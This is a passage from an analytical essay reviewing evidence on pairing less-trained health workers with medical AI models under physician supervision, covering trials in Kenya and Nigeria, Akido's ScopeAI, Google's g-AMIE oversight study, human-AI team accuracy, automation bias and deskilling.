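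Three academic physicians, who read only the written records, reviewed 59 patients chosen because the treating physician had seen a serious risk of harm or a large change between the two plans. They judged that the tool reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The treating physicians, grading the same patients, saw a drop of about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the academics gave the model more credit for recommending extra care. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that the extra treatment would work.

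This is the strongest reason to be cautious about the better ratings in Kenya, which also came from people reading notes. But the treating physicians are an imperfect standard too, since they had not ordered a blood test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. The workers also had no coaching like Penda's, and they were seeing patients beyond their usual range. They said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician.

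The experiment also directly tested the objection to Autor's case. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, so their judgment improved the share by only about five percentage points. Abaluck and colleagues then gave the model the physician's account of the history and examination in place of the worker's. Its advice on tests improved, so poor information from the worker was part of the problem, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

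There is less evidence from elsewhere. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. All five models they tested answered a sample of these questions better than local clinicians did. The models also outperformed the clinicians in Kinyarwanda, though with slightly lower scores. The models can therefore give good advice, but these results don't show what a worker would do with it. Tundra Space's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning* describes an Indian pilot study in which nurses were to use a model with 672 patients. The study was due to finish in July 2026, and no results have been published yet.

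### Whether the person in the room can be someone other than a physician

The Kenyan trial supports the premise that the person with the patient need not be a physician, but mostly because of the officers' work and much less because of the model. The officers diagnosed and prescribed without a physician approving each case, and about 98% of their patients had no treatment failure, with or without the tool. Their patients were also easier to treat than many, since the trial excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival and only 1.5% were over 55. The man with chest pain would have been older than nearly all of them.

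The trial also did not compare officers with physicians. The Nigerian experiment did compare extension workers with physicians, and the model closed very little of the gap. A clinic that cannot hire a physician may still find the tool worth having, since it is cheap and the trial found no sign of harm, though it could have missed very rare harms. There is no evidence yet that clinics able to hire a physician would do as well with an officer and a model.

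Both groups had about three years of clinical training, so they had at least some of the basic training Autor considers necessary. Nobody has run a comparable trial with medical assistants, who have much less. They might follow good advice more readily than Penda's officers did, because they would have fewer opinions of their own. For the same reason, they would be less likely to notice when a red alert was wrong, as 4% were.

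## Physicians who approve work done by assistants and models

A medical assistant who cannot tell when a model is wrong needs someone else to catch the error. In the proposal to pair less-trained staff with models, that person is a physician who is responsible for several assistants at once and did not see the patient.

### Forms of supervision

Supervision can mean anything from standing beside a student at the bedside to signing a stack of charts at the end of the month. A supervisor in the room sees the patient and can take over, while one on call hears only about the patients the worker is worried about. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ASHABot, a chatbot for Indian village health workers who have a few weeks' training. It passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an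 answer, but this works only if the chatbot can identify those questions.

Other supervisors look at the work after it is done, and may see a recording, a transcript, or just a summary that somebody else wrote. American nurse practitioners who work under a written agreement with a physician, for example, may have some of their charts or prescriptions audited afterwards.

For patients, it matters most whether a physician approves the advice before they receive it. If a physician discovers on Friday that a patient was given the wrong prescription on Monday, she can phone him, but he has already taken the tablets for four days. Approving prescriptions beforehand prevents this, but it makes patients wait.

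Developers of medical chatbots have tried several of these arrangements. Live monitoring, as in the Boston test of Google's AMIE, protects patients but saves no physician time. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each reply from the chatbot Mo, and can edit the reply or take over. Vedadi and colleagues object that such checking requires a doctor to be free whenever a patient is typing. They propose asynchronous oversight instead, in which the physician reviews the case at a convenient time after the interview, and the patient gets no advice until the physician approves it.

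### Medical assistants guided by ScopeAI

Akido, a Los Angeles company with about 100 clinics, already uses something close to this with real patients. Its software, ScopeAI, listens to the visit and uses the patient's answers to choose the next questions for a medical assistant to ask. It then drafts a report with a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of the reasons for each decision. Akido (2025) announced that one "provider" could oversee a team of these assistants and keep more time for complicated patients. A "provider" can be a nurse practitioner or physician assistant as well as a physician.

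The timing of the review differs between settings. Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI* describes 45-minute visits at Akido's clinics in Southern California, where a physician reviews and changes the draft plan in real time. In the company's street medicine programme, which treats homeless people, the physician is usually off site and reviews the case later the same day.

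LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?*, a CalMatters report from January 2026, describes a demonstration of ScopeAI with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing. ScopeAI asked several follow-up questions, suggested chronic bronchitis or COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways, and proposed a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler. If she were a real patient, a doctor would then approve the prescription, change the plan or arrange to see her.

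In the street programme, the person using the tablet may be an outreach worker with no medical training. Heart failure can also make a 56-year-old woman breathless, and swollen neck veins would suggest it. An outreach worker could check the woman's neck if prompted on the screen, but even physicians often disagree about whether neck veins are swollen.

### Akido's figures

The company says the arrangement lets doctors care for many more people. Karthik Murali, who runs its programmes for poor patients, told LAist that each street medicine doctor used to have about 200 patients at a time and now has about 350. Matthew Siegler, another executive, gave a higher figure in Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Based Platform Supports Community Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (2026), saying providers see 2.5 to 3 times as many patients as before. Murali's figures are for case load and Siegler's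 seems to count patients seen, so both could be right.

Akido also says that the correct diagnosis is among ScopeAI's top three suggestions 99% of the time. If "correct" means the diagnosis the physician chose after reading those suggestions, very high agreement is almost guaranteed. The company claims five times as much face-to-face time with patients, but much of that time in a ScopeAI visit is with an assistant rather than a physician.

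According to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*, Akido has cut emergency department visits by 40% in some areas. This is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people often join a medical programme when they are sickest, and many would have gone to hospital less in the following months anyway.

The most persuasive figure is the time it takes to start treatment for opioid addiction. Murali says that eight in ten of the street patients have a substance use disorder, and that the programme can start them on medication for opioid addiction within four hours of first contact. Elsewhere they might wait days or weeks for an appointment, at risk of overdose the whole time. Remote approval suits opioid addiction unusually well, and much better than it suits breathlessness, because the diagnosis rests largely on what patients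 say about their drug use and the treatments are well established.

### Consent, payment and patients on low incomes

Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician, argued in an opinion piece quoted by LAist that nobody should try out AI on patients who are homeless or poor. Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for a California health foundation's investment fund, is more hopeful but wants safeguards, including openness with patients and their consent. Consent is difficult here because a man in an encampment who hasn't seen a doctor in years can refuse ScopeAI but may have no other way of getting a prescription that day.

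Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for all of Akido's street medicine. Emma Mayerson, who heads the nonprofit that brought Akido and its partners together in the San Francisco Bay Area, told Healthcare Innovation that very few programmes of this type had managed to support themselves, and that she hoped AI would change that. If the finances depend on each physician covering more patients, though, every extra minute of review costs the programme money. Patients cannot tell how long the physician spent on their case.

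But many of these patients would otherwise get no care. In one survey of homeless Californians, nearly a quarter had been unable to get medical care they needed in the previous six months, and only 39% had a primary care provider. Tran worries that if clinics for the poor don't use AI, only wealthy communities will benefit from it. That seems a good reason to try the arrangement with homeless patients, but also to measure how they fare, which an increase in case load doesn't show.

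### The physician's place in the July 2026 expansion

Akido (2026) announced in July that it was building "the first AI-native health system in the United States" by extending ScopeAI across its clinics, virtual care and street medicine. The company now describes the physician's role differently. According to MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics*, the software listens during the visit and gives the physician a "diagnostic head start". The article quotes Jocelyn Dee, a street physician who uses ScopeAI with her patients and says it gets her "to the real issue fast".

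Pennic (2026), in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*, quotes Akido's chief executive, Prashant Samant, as saying that the software frees physicians for "what only a human doctor can do". Neither this article nor Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S* mentions medical assistants or one provider overseeing a team of them. The Healthcare Innovation article does describe community health workers sending information to a physician for review, but it took that passage from the publication's February article.

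So the emphasis has moved from a physician who supervises assistants to one who sees patients with the software's help. The practice may not have changed, since nothing in these reports suggests that the street teams have given up remote approval. The two arrangements still need separate evidence, because a doctor like Dee can examine the patient and ignore a foolish suggestion. Good results from her visits would therefore be weak evidence about visits by outreach workers. Pennic's article repeats the fivefold increase in face-to-face time and the patient satisfaction score from the 2025 announcement, so those figures don't measure how the expanded service is doing.

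### An interview without advice

Akido has not published a controlled comparison of its arrangement. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, ran the most detailed experiment on asynchronous oversight. They built a version of AMIE called g-AMIE, for "guardrailed AMIE", which interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or tell them what to do.

The system's dialogue agent would interview the woman with pain low on her right side much as AMIE interviewed the patients in Boston, until she had corrected its summary. It would then tell her that a physician will receive the transcript, instead of offering possible diagnoses.

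A second part of g-AMIE, the guardrail agent, reads each reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains individual medical advice, the agent rewrites it, up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because a model trained to be helpful may give such advice when a frightened patient asks what is wrong with her. In one test, a patient asked about cancer, and g-AMIE replied that it understood the worry but could not discuss specific possibilities.

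A third part turns the conversation into a SOAP note and drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and the next steps. SOAP, a standard format that physicians have used for decades, stands for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination findings and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan.

The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on one screen. She can edit the note and the message, and then decides whether to send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She remains accountable for that decision.

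### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. British guidance expects physician assistants to be able to handle only half of the conditions on their own. Each actor played the same case once each for g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rules as the software, so they interviewed by text, gave no advice, and wrote a note and a draft message. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who or what had done the interview, and another group of physicians graded the results.

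| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Important warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First diagnosis correct, by automated grading | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

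Management was harder for everyone. By automated grading, g-AMIE's plans included only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, and the two groups of clinicians managed 33% to 34%. The reviewing physicians thought that half of g-AMIE's plans needed a clinically significant edit. (Their edits did not reliably improve the diagnoses.)

The study is a poor measure of how well the clinicians do their ordinary work. Vedadi and colleagues warn that it "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities", and they give convincing reasons. The clinicians had no training in typed interviews or in holding back advice. Medical schools teach doctors to link their questions to a diagnosis as they go, so a ban on discussing diagnoses may have disrupted their thinking. One of the early-career physicians broke the rules by telling a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that blood tests were on the way. For the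 same reasons, the results don't show that nurse practitioners take better histories than doctors.

In the clearest result, experienced physicians were willing to act on a model's interview without speaking to the patient in 56 of 60 cases. That figure may be a little high. In interviews afterwards, some of the physicians complained that the screen gave them too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. A physician who wanted to ask one more question had to either send the message or order a new consultation.

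### Minutes of review

Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took a physician about 60% as long as a full typed consultation took in an earlier AMIE study. The 6.7% of patients whose message the physician would not send also need a full consultation, which raises the average time per patient to about 67% of a consultation. She could therefore cover about 150 patients in the time it takes to see 100.

If the assistants' visits take as long as a physician's would, two physicians can supervise three assistants, and the team sees as many patients as three physicians working alone, a gain of 50% per physician. The clinic pays three assistants instead of one physician, which may not save money where physicians' salaries are low. Akido's rise from 200 to 350 patients per doctor is a slightly larger gain, at 75%. Physicians would have to review visits much faster than those in this study did to reach the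 tripling that Siegler describes.

The number of assistants a physician supervises can be a misleading measure of efficiency. At the study's rates, a physician whose own consultations last 20 minutes would spend a little over 13 minutes on each of her assistants' patients. She could keep up with three assistants if their visits lasted 45 minutes, as at Akido's clinics, but only one and a half if their visits lasted 20 minutes. Either way, she would cover about 36 patients in an eight-hour day.

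Doctors are slower when they type, so the saving compared with a spoken consultation would probably be smaller than 40%. On the other hand, the physicians were new to the task, and g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians', so many of the edits only shortened them. Better notes and some practice might well reduce the reviewing time, although the physicians also said that reviewing took real effort, which limits how many hours a person can spend on it.

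### What a reviewer cannot see

A reviewer can catch a mistake that conflicts with something else on the page, such as a drug the patient is allergic to or a plan that doesn't fit the diagnosis. In one of g-AMIE's cases, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then listed an inflamed gallbladder as unlikely. That would look reasonable to someone who read only the note, but a physician who checked the transcript could find the pain mentioned there and correct the note.

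A question that nobody asked is harder to spot. If the note on the woman with pain low on her right side reads "not pregnant, period last week", the physician sees nothing to correct. She could see from the transcript that nobody asked whether the period was normal, but she would have to think of that question herself, and the note is supposed to save her from reading the transcript.

Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, told LAist about a patient with scabies, an itchy skin infestation that he would normally treat with a prescribed wash. The patient had no shower, so Feldman chose tablets, with one dose for that day and another for a week later. He then had to decide whether to hand over the second dose, which might get lost or stolen, send the patient to a pharmacy, or try to find him again. Feldman doubts that AI would have known to ask about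 a shower. He also thinks that a doctor who had not met the patient and seen where he lived could not have made the decision.

Feldman is partly right. Akido could quickly add a question about showers to ScopeAI, and an outreach worker who knows the camp might mention the problem without being asked. But the next patient will have a different difficulty, and a reviewer reading a note like "scabies, prescribed wash" has no reason to suspect one.

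Some of g-AMIE's omissions were probably harmless. It missed more than a third of the warning symptoms on the examiners' lists, yet the graders thought the physician had too little information in only 6.7% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a very good clinician would not ask about everything on such a list. But the graders could tell which gaps mattered because they had the answers to each case, which a supervising physician would not have.

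Physical signs that nobody looked for are even harder for the reviewing physician to catch, because a transcript doesn't show them. If the man with chest pain has a murmur that the assistant missed or never listened for, the physician reads either "heart sounds normal" or a blank. A blank is safer because she at least knows that nobody examined him. The objective section of g-AMIE's notes was often empty, and the clinicians consistently did better on that section. Video consultations like those in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* would give her a recording to watch, but she still could not feel the patient's abdomen.

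### How many errors get through

A calculation using assumed figures illustrates how much these invisible errors matter. Ten in every 100 drafts contain an important error. The physician works eight hours a day and sees one in ten patients herself for 20 minutes, which adds an average of two minutes per patient to the reviewing time. The longer she spends on each review, the more of the visible errors she catches. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out any errors she finds while seeing patients in person.

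The share of patients left with an error is *e* × (1 − (1 − *u*) × *d*), where *e* is the share of drafts that contain an error, *u* is the share of those errors that leave no trace in the record, and *d* is the share of the remaining errors that the physician catches. The last two columns of the table give this share when every error leaves a trace (*u* = 0) and when four in ten leave none (*u* = 0.4).

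| Minutes per review | Visible errors caught | Patients covered per day | Errors left per 100 patients, all visible | Errors left per 100 patients, four in ten invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 120 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 80 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 75% | 48 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 85% | 34 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

If the same physician saw every patient herself, she would see 24 a day and, by assumption, make an important error with five in every 100. When all the assistants' errors are visible, a four-minute review leaves fewer errors than that and lets her cover more than three times as many patients. When four in ten are invisible, only the 12-minute review does as well as she would alone, and it lets her cover just ten more patients a day. Longer reviews soon stop helping, because even a perfect reviewer would miss the four errors per 100 that are invisible. For people who would otherwise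 see nobody, 7.6 errors per 100 might still be a great improvement.

The assumed error rate may be too low. In the Nigerian experiment, physicians found errors in well over half of the health workers' original plans, though presumably not all of the errors were important. The share of errors that leave no trace is unknown, and a clinic cannot learn it from its reviews because the reviewers never see those errors. A physician would have to re-examine some of the patients, as in the Nigerian experiment. For the physician who covers 80 patients a day, re-examining one in 50, chosen at random, would take about half an hour a day.

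## Whether a physician's review makes the result better

The estimates for a physician who covers 80 patients a day counted the errors she catches but not any errors she introduces by replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. If the model is right often enough, she may introduce more errors than she corrects, and patients would then do better without her review.

### The case for unsupervised models

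Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argue along these lines in their *JAMA* commentary of August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which they wrote with Abe Baker-Butler and Neal Khosla. They reject the physician Robert Wachter's view that physicians aided by AI will give the best care, while AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Their argument has four steps:

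1. Models already match or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks, from eliciting information to managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because models are improving and physicians who rely on them lose skill.
3. When a machine alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a physician who corrects it is likely to make its work worse.
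4. Unsupervised models may therefore soon give the best care for these tasks, and could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

Two of the authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI.

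Most of their evidence for the first step comes from tests on paper or with actors. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated AMIE's way of drawing out the patient's complaint favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. One trial involved real patients with type 2 diabetes, but it tested insulin adjustment, a much narrower task than diagnosis. Patients who used a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

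The first step is fairly well supported for diagnosis from a good written description, but less so for triage and for listing dangerous alternative diagnoses. The third step matters more for the proposal to pair less-trained staff with models, because it implies that the supervising physician does harm.

### How a check can make things worse

Let *a* be the share of cases the model gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the physician corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. After her review, the share of right answers is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Her review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *as*.

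As models improve, a physician has to be more selective about when to overrule them if her review is to make the result better. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. A physician who corrects half of its ten errors gains five cases. If she also changes one in ten of its right answers to a wrong one, she loses nine, and the total falls to 86. To break even, she can spoil no more than one right answer in 18. If the model is right in 98 cases, correcting half of its errors gains only one case, so she can spoil no more than one right answer in 98.

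The commentary compares medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers playing alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has the whole position, whereas the notes given to a model may omit a murmur. A physician who examines the patient can supply the missing fact. In nearly all the trials of physicians with models, however, the physicians read the same notes as the model, so they could contribute only their judgment.

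### Physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary resources, and the rest could not use a language model. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

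Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts, while the physicians got no training, and 14 of the 50 had used ChatGPT at most once. GPT-4 also attempted each case only three times, so its true lead over the physicians without it could be from 2 to 30 points.

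GPT-4 did improve physicians' scores on management. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 physicians planned treatment for five cases whose details emerged gradually. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. Those with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but the extra time did not fully explain their higher scores. The scoring did not penalize wrong answers, so the researchers rated harm separately. They found that 7.7% of answers from physicians with GPT-4 could have caused severe harm, compared with 7.5% of answers from physicians without it.

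Neither trial shows that a physician improves a model's answers. The management trial doesn't show that a physician makes them worse either, because the estimated effect ranged from physicians with GPT-4 doing 9 points worse than GPT-4 alone to doing 7 points better.

### A hundred and six experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from many fields, is the main support for the claim about teams. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. MIT Sloan, where Malone works, reports that the combinations did best at creating content and at tasks where people outperformed AI. Medical Economics reports that adding a person made the results significantly worse when AI was the better of the two.

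This contradicts what *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* calls the "fundamental theorem of informatics", that a person with a computer will outperform either alone. But the experiments had all appeared by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, so none of them could have used a current model. A physician working with the machine can also do better than the physician alone, even if the machine alone does better still, and that improvement is what matters to a clinic that isn't allowed to use the machine alone.

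A later review of 52 clinical studies reached similar conclusions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes it as finding that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams of a clinician and an AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one member handed its work to the other. Asynchronous oversight is a hand-off, so on this evidence it may be one of the less effective ways to use a physician.

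Writing may be an exception. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of AI drafts revised by physicians would score 4 or higher, compared with 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% of texts by AI alone. Editing a message before a patient reads it, as a supervising physician does, is closer to this task than to diagnosis.

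### A system built for working together

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) asked whether the physicians in Goh's trial had gained so little because the chatbot had not been designed for teamwork. They gave 70 physicians the same six cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The physician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. One group saw the model's analysis first, while the other answered first and could then revise.

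| Trial | Physicians without a model | Physicians with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 92 physicians (means) | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Joint diagnosis, 70 physicians (means) | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (physician first) | 87% |

The redesigned system worked much better than the ordinary chatbot. It mainly reduced the number of very poor answers. Some of the improvement may have come from the physicians, who had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial. The 75% also comes from one group's answers before it revised them, and a second look at a case might have helped a little even without a model.

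The physicians still did no better than the model alone. After seeing its analysis, they improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The physicians' answers also influenced the model. When it received a physician's answers along with the case, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. The researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answers. A second opinion is less useful if it mostly repeats the first, so a clinic that wants an independent check should not show the model the clinician's diagnosis.

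### Larger trials and newer models

The newer version of *First, do NOHARM* includes a randomized trial in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for real cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans were better when they could use AI, but still scored below those of the leading models alone.

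The physicians had left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions, but they had also thought of appropriate steps that it missed. The researchers calculated that if the physicians had included the valuable suggestions, their plans would have been better than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's. This estimate is optimistic, because specialists had already identified the valuable suggestions, and a physician with a patient waiting would have to do that herself. Still, because the physicians thought of steps the model missed, it is hard to argue that they can only make its plans worse.

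Two other experiments gave less clear results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared assisted physicians with the AI alone and found no significant difference, but the study was too imprecise to rule out a large one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians reading scans did better with a model's advice, but the benefit depended heavily on how the model presented the advice. A list of possible diagnoses raised their accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

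### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A physician who works with a model can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice because the machine gave it. Algorithm aversion means distrusting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Research cited in the *JAMA* article found aversion in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, and it was strongest among highly trained experts.

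In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes in the same people. Forty-six physicians, most of them fully trained and working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They could then change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

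The next table breaks down their 736 answers, using figures calculated from the published counts.

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 467 of 473 right at the end | 31 of 48 right at the end |
| Physician wrong at first | 110 of 171 right at the end | 0 of 44 right at the end |

Physicians accepted CORA's correction 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and rejected its advice 65% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. Good advice was much more common than bad, so they made more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Penda's clinical officers in Nairobi also left a good deal of sound advice unused.

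CORA alone was right 644 times, or 87.5% of the time. The physicians ended with 608 right answers. They corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors but rejected 67 of its right answers, which is consistent with the argument in the *JAMA* paper. To match CORA's score, they would have had to reject fewer than half as many right answers or correct more than twice as many errors. When CORA and the physician were both wrong at first, the physician never reached the right answer.

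Physicians were more likely to trust CORA's answer when they thought a cited source supported it, whether or not the answer was right. They accepted right advice 77% of the time when they saw support, compared with 34% when they didn't. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they didn't. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Even so, a supervisor can check a model's references and still miss an error in its conclusion.

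Training in the use of AI does not seem to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. Half could consult sound recommendations from GPT-4o on six cases. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted the advice. The group offered sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group offered flawed advice.

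If the whole drop came from the three altered cases, physicians still got the diagnosis right in about 62% of them, so the errors misled many physicians but far from all. No group worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The model was also wrong half the time, which is unusually often. With a model that is rarely wrong, physicians might become less watchful and miss a larger share of its errors.

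### What the averages leave out

Critics of the *JAMA* commentary object that most of its evidence comes from simulations, which the commentary acknowledges. Ranji adds that decades of work on hospital quality show that improving measurable steps in care often doesn't make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which found better treatment plans on paper but no clear benefit to patients.

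That trial fits Ranji's general point, but it tested people working with a model, not a model alone. In defense of the *JAMA* paper, one could reply that the officers ignored much of the advice, and that the outcome might have been better if nobody could overrule it. Ranji's demand for evidence on outcomes also applies to the case for physician review. None of the trials of joint diagnosis or management followed any patients to see whether a physician's review helped them.

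Some of the best evidence from real patients concerns images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial shows that radiologists can work well with AI, but it had no group in which AI read the scans alone. Sánchez also describes a precedent for unsupervised AI in a very narrow task, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87% of cases.

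A physician's review may also be worthwhile if it catches rare, serious errors. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a physician stops one fatal mistake by the model but, through needless changes to its advice, delays recovery from a minor illness in ten patients. Her average accuracy is then lower than the model's, but most people would still want her to check. Even the safest system in *First, do NOHARM* gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases. That rate is too high for a clinic to dismiss, though doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the same cases.

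Nobody has shown that reviewers catch the serious errors in particular. Chanda and colleagues' physicians kept the right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong, but the study did not measure how dangerous CORA's errors were. Most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions, which are hard to spot in a plan that otherwise looks sensible. Physicians might do much better if they checked each plan for particular dangers than if they read it to see whether they generally agreed, but trials have not yet compared the two approaches.

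Case-by-case review can also miss a model's consistent weaknesses. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system that hospitals were already using when an outside evaluation found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from others (0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). Routine use had not revealed the problem. Finding such weaknesses requires regularly comparing the model's output with what happened to patients, which is separate from approving individual plans.

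### Whether supervisors would lose their skills

The *JAMA* article predicts that physicians' skills will decline as they rely on AI, which is known as deskilling. Its best-known evidence is a study from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when the software was off.

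The physicians found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, but in 22.4% of those they examined without it in the three months afterwards. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

The drop may have other explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients also differed, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the software should have made up for more of it. The number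 of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards, differences that could be due to chance. The trial used a different measure and included few doctors, so it does not refute the Polish result. It does make a large and general loss of skill less likely.

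Both studies are limited evidence about supervisors, because the doctors continued to do every colonoscopy themselves, whereas a physician who supervises from another building may rarely take a history or listen to a heart. A supervisor needs to know from experience what patients leave out in order to notice that nobody asked the woman with abdominal pain whether her last period was normal. The supervisor may keep that knowledge for years, or lose it without noticing, since reading notes would not test it. If a clinic has her re-examine a random sample of patients to find errors that are invisible in the notes, she also gets some of the practice she needs.

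Deskilling therefore supports the *JAMA* conclusion only where models can do the work without physicians. If physicians must still take over a model's hardest cases, their loss of skill is a reason to give them regular practice without it.

### How new physicians would learn

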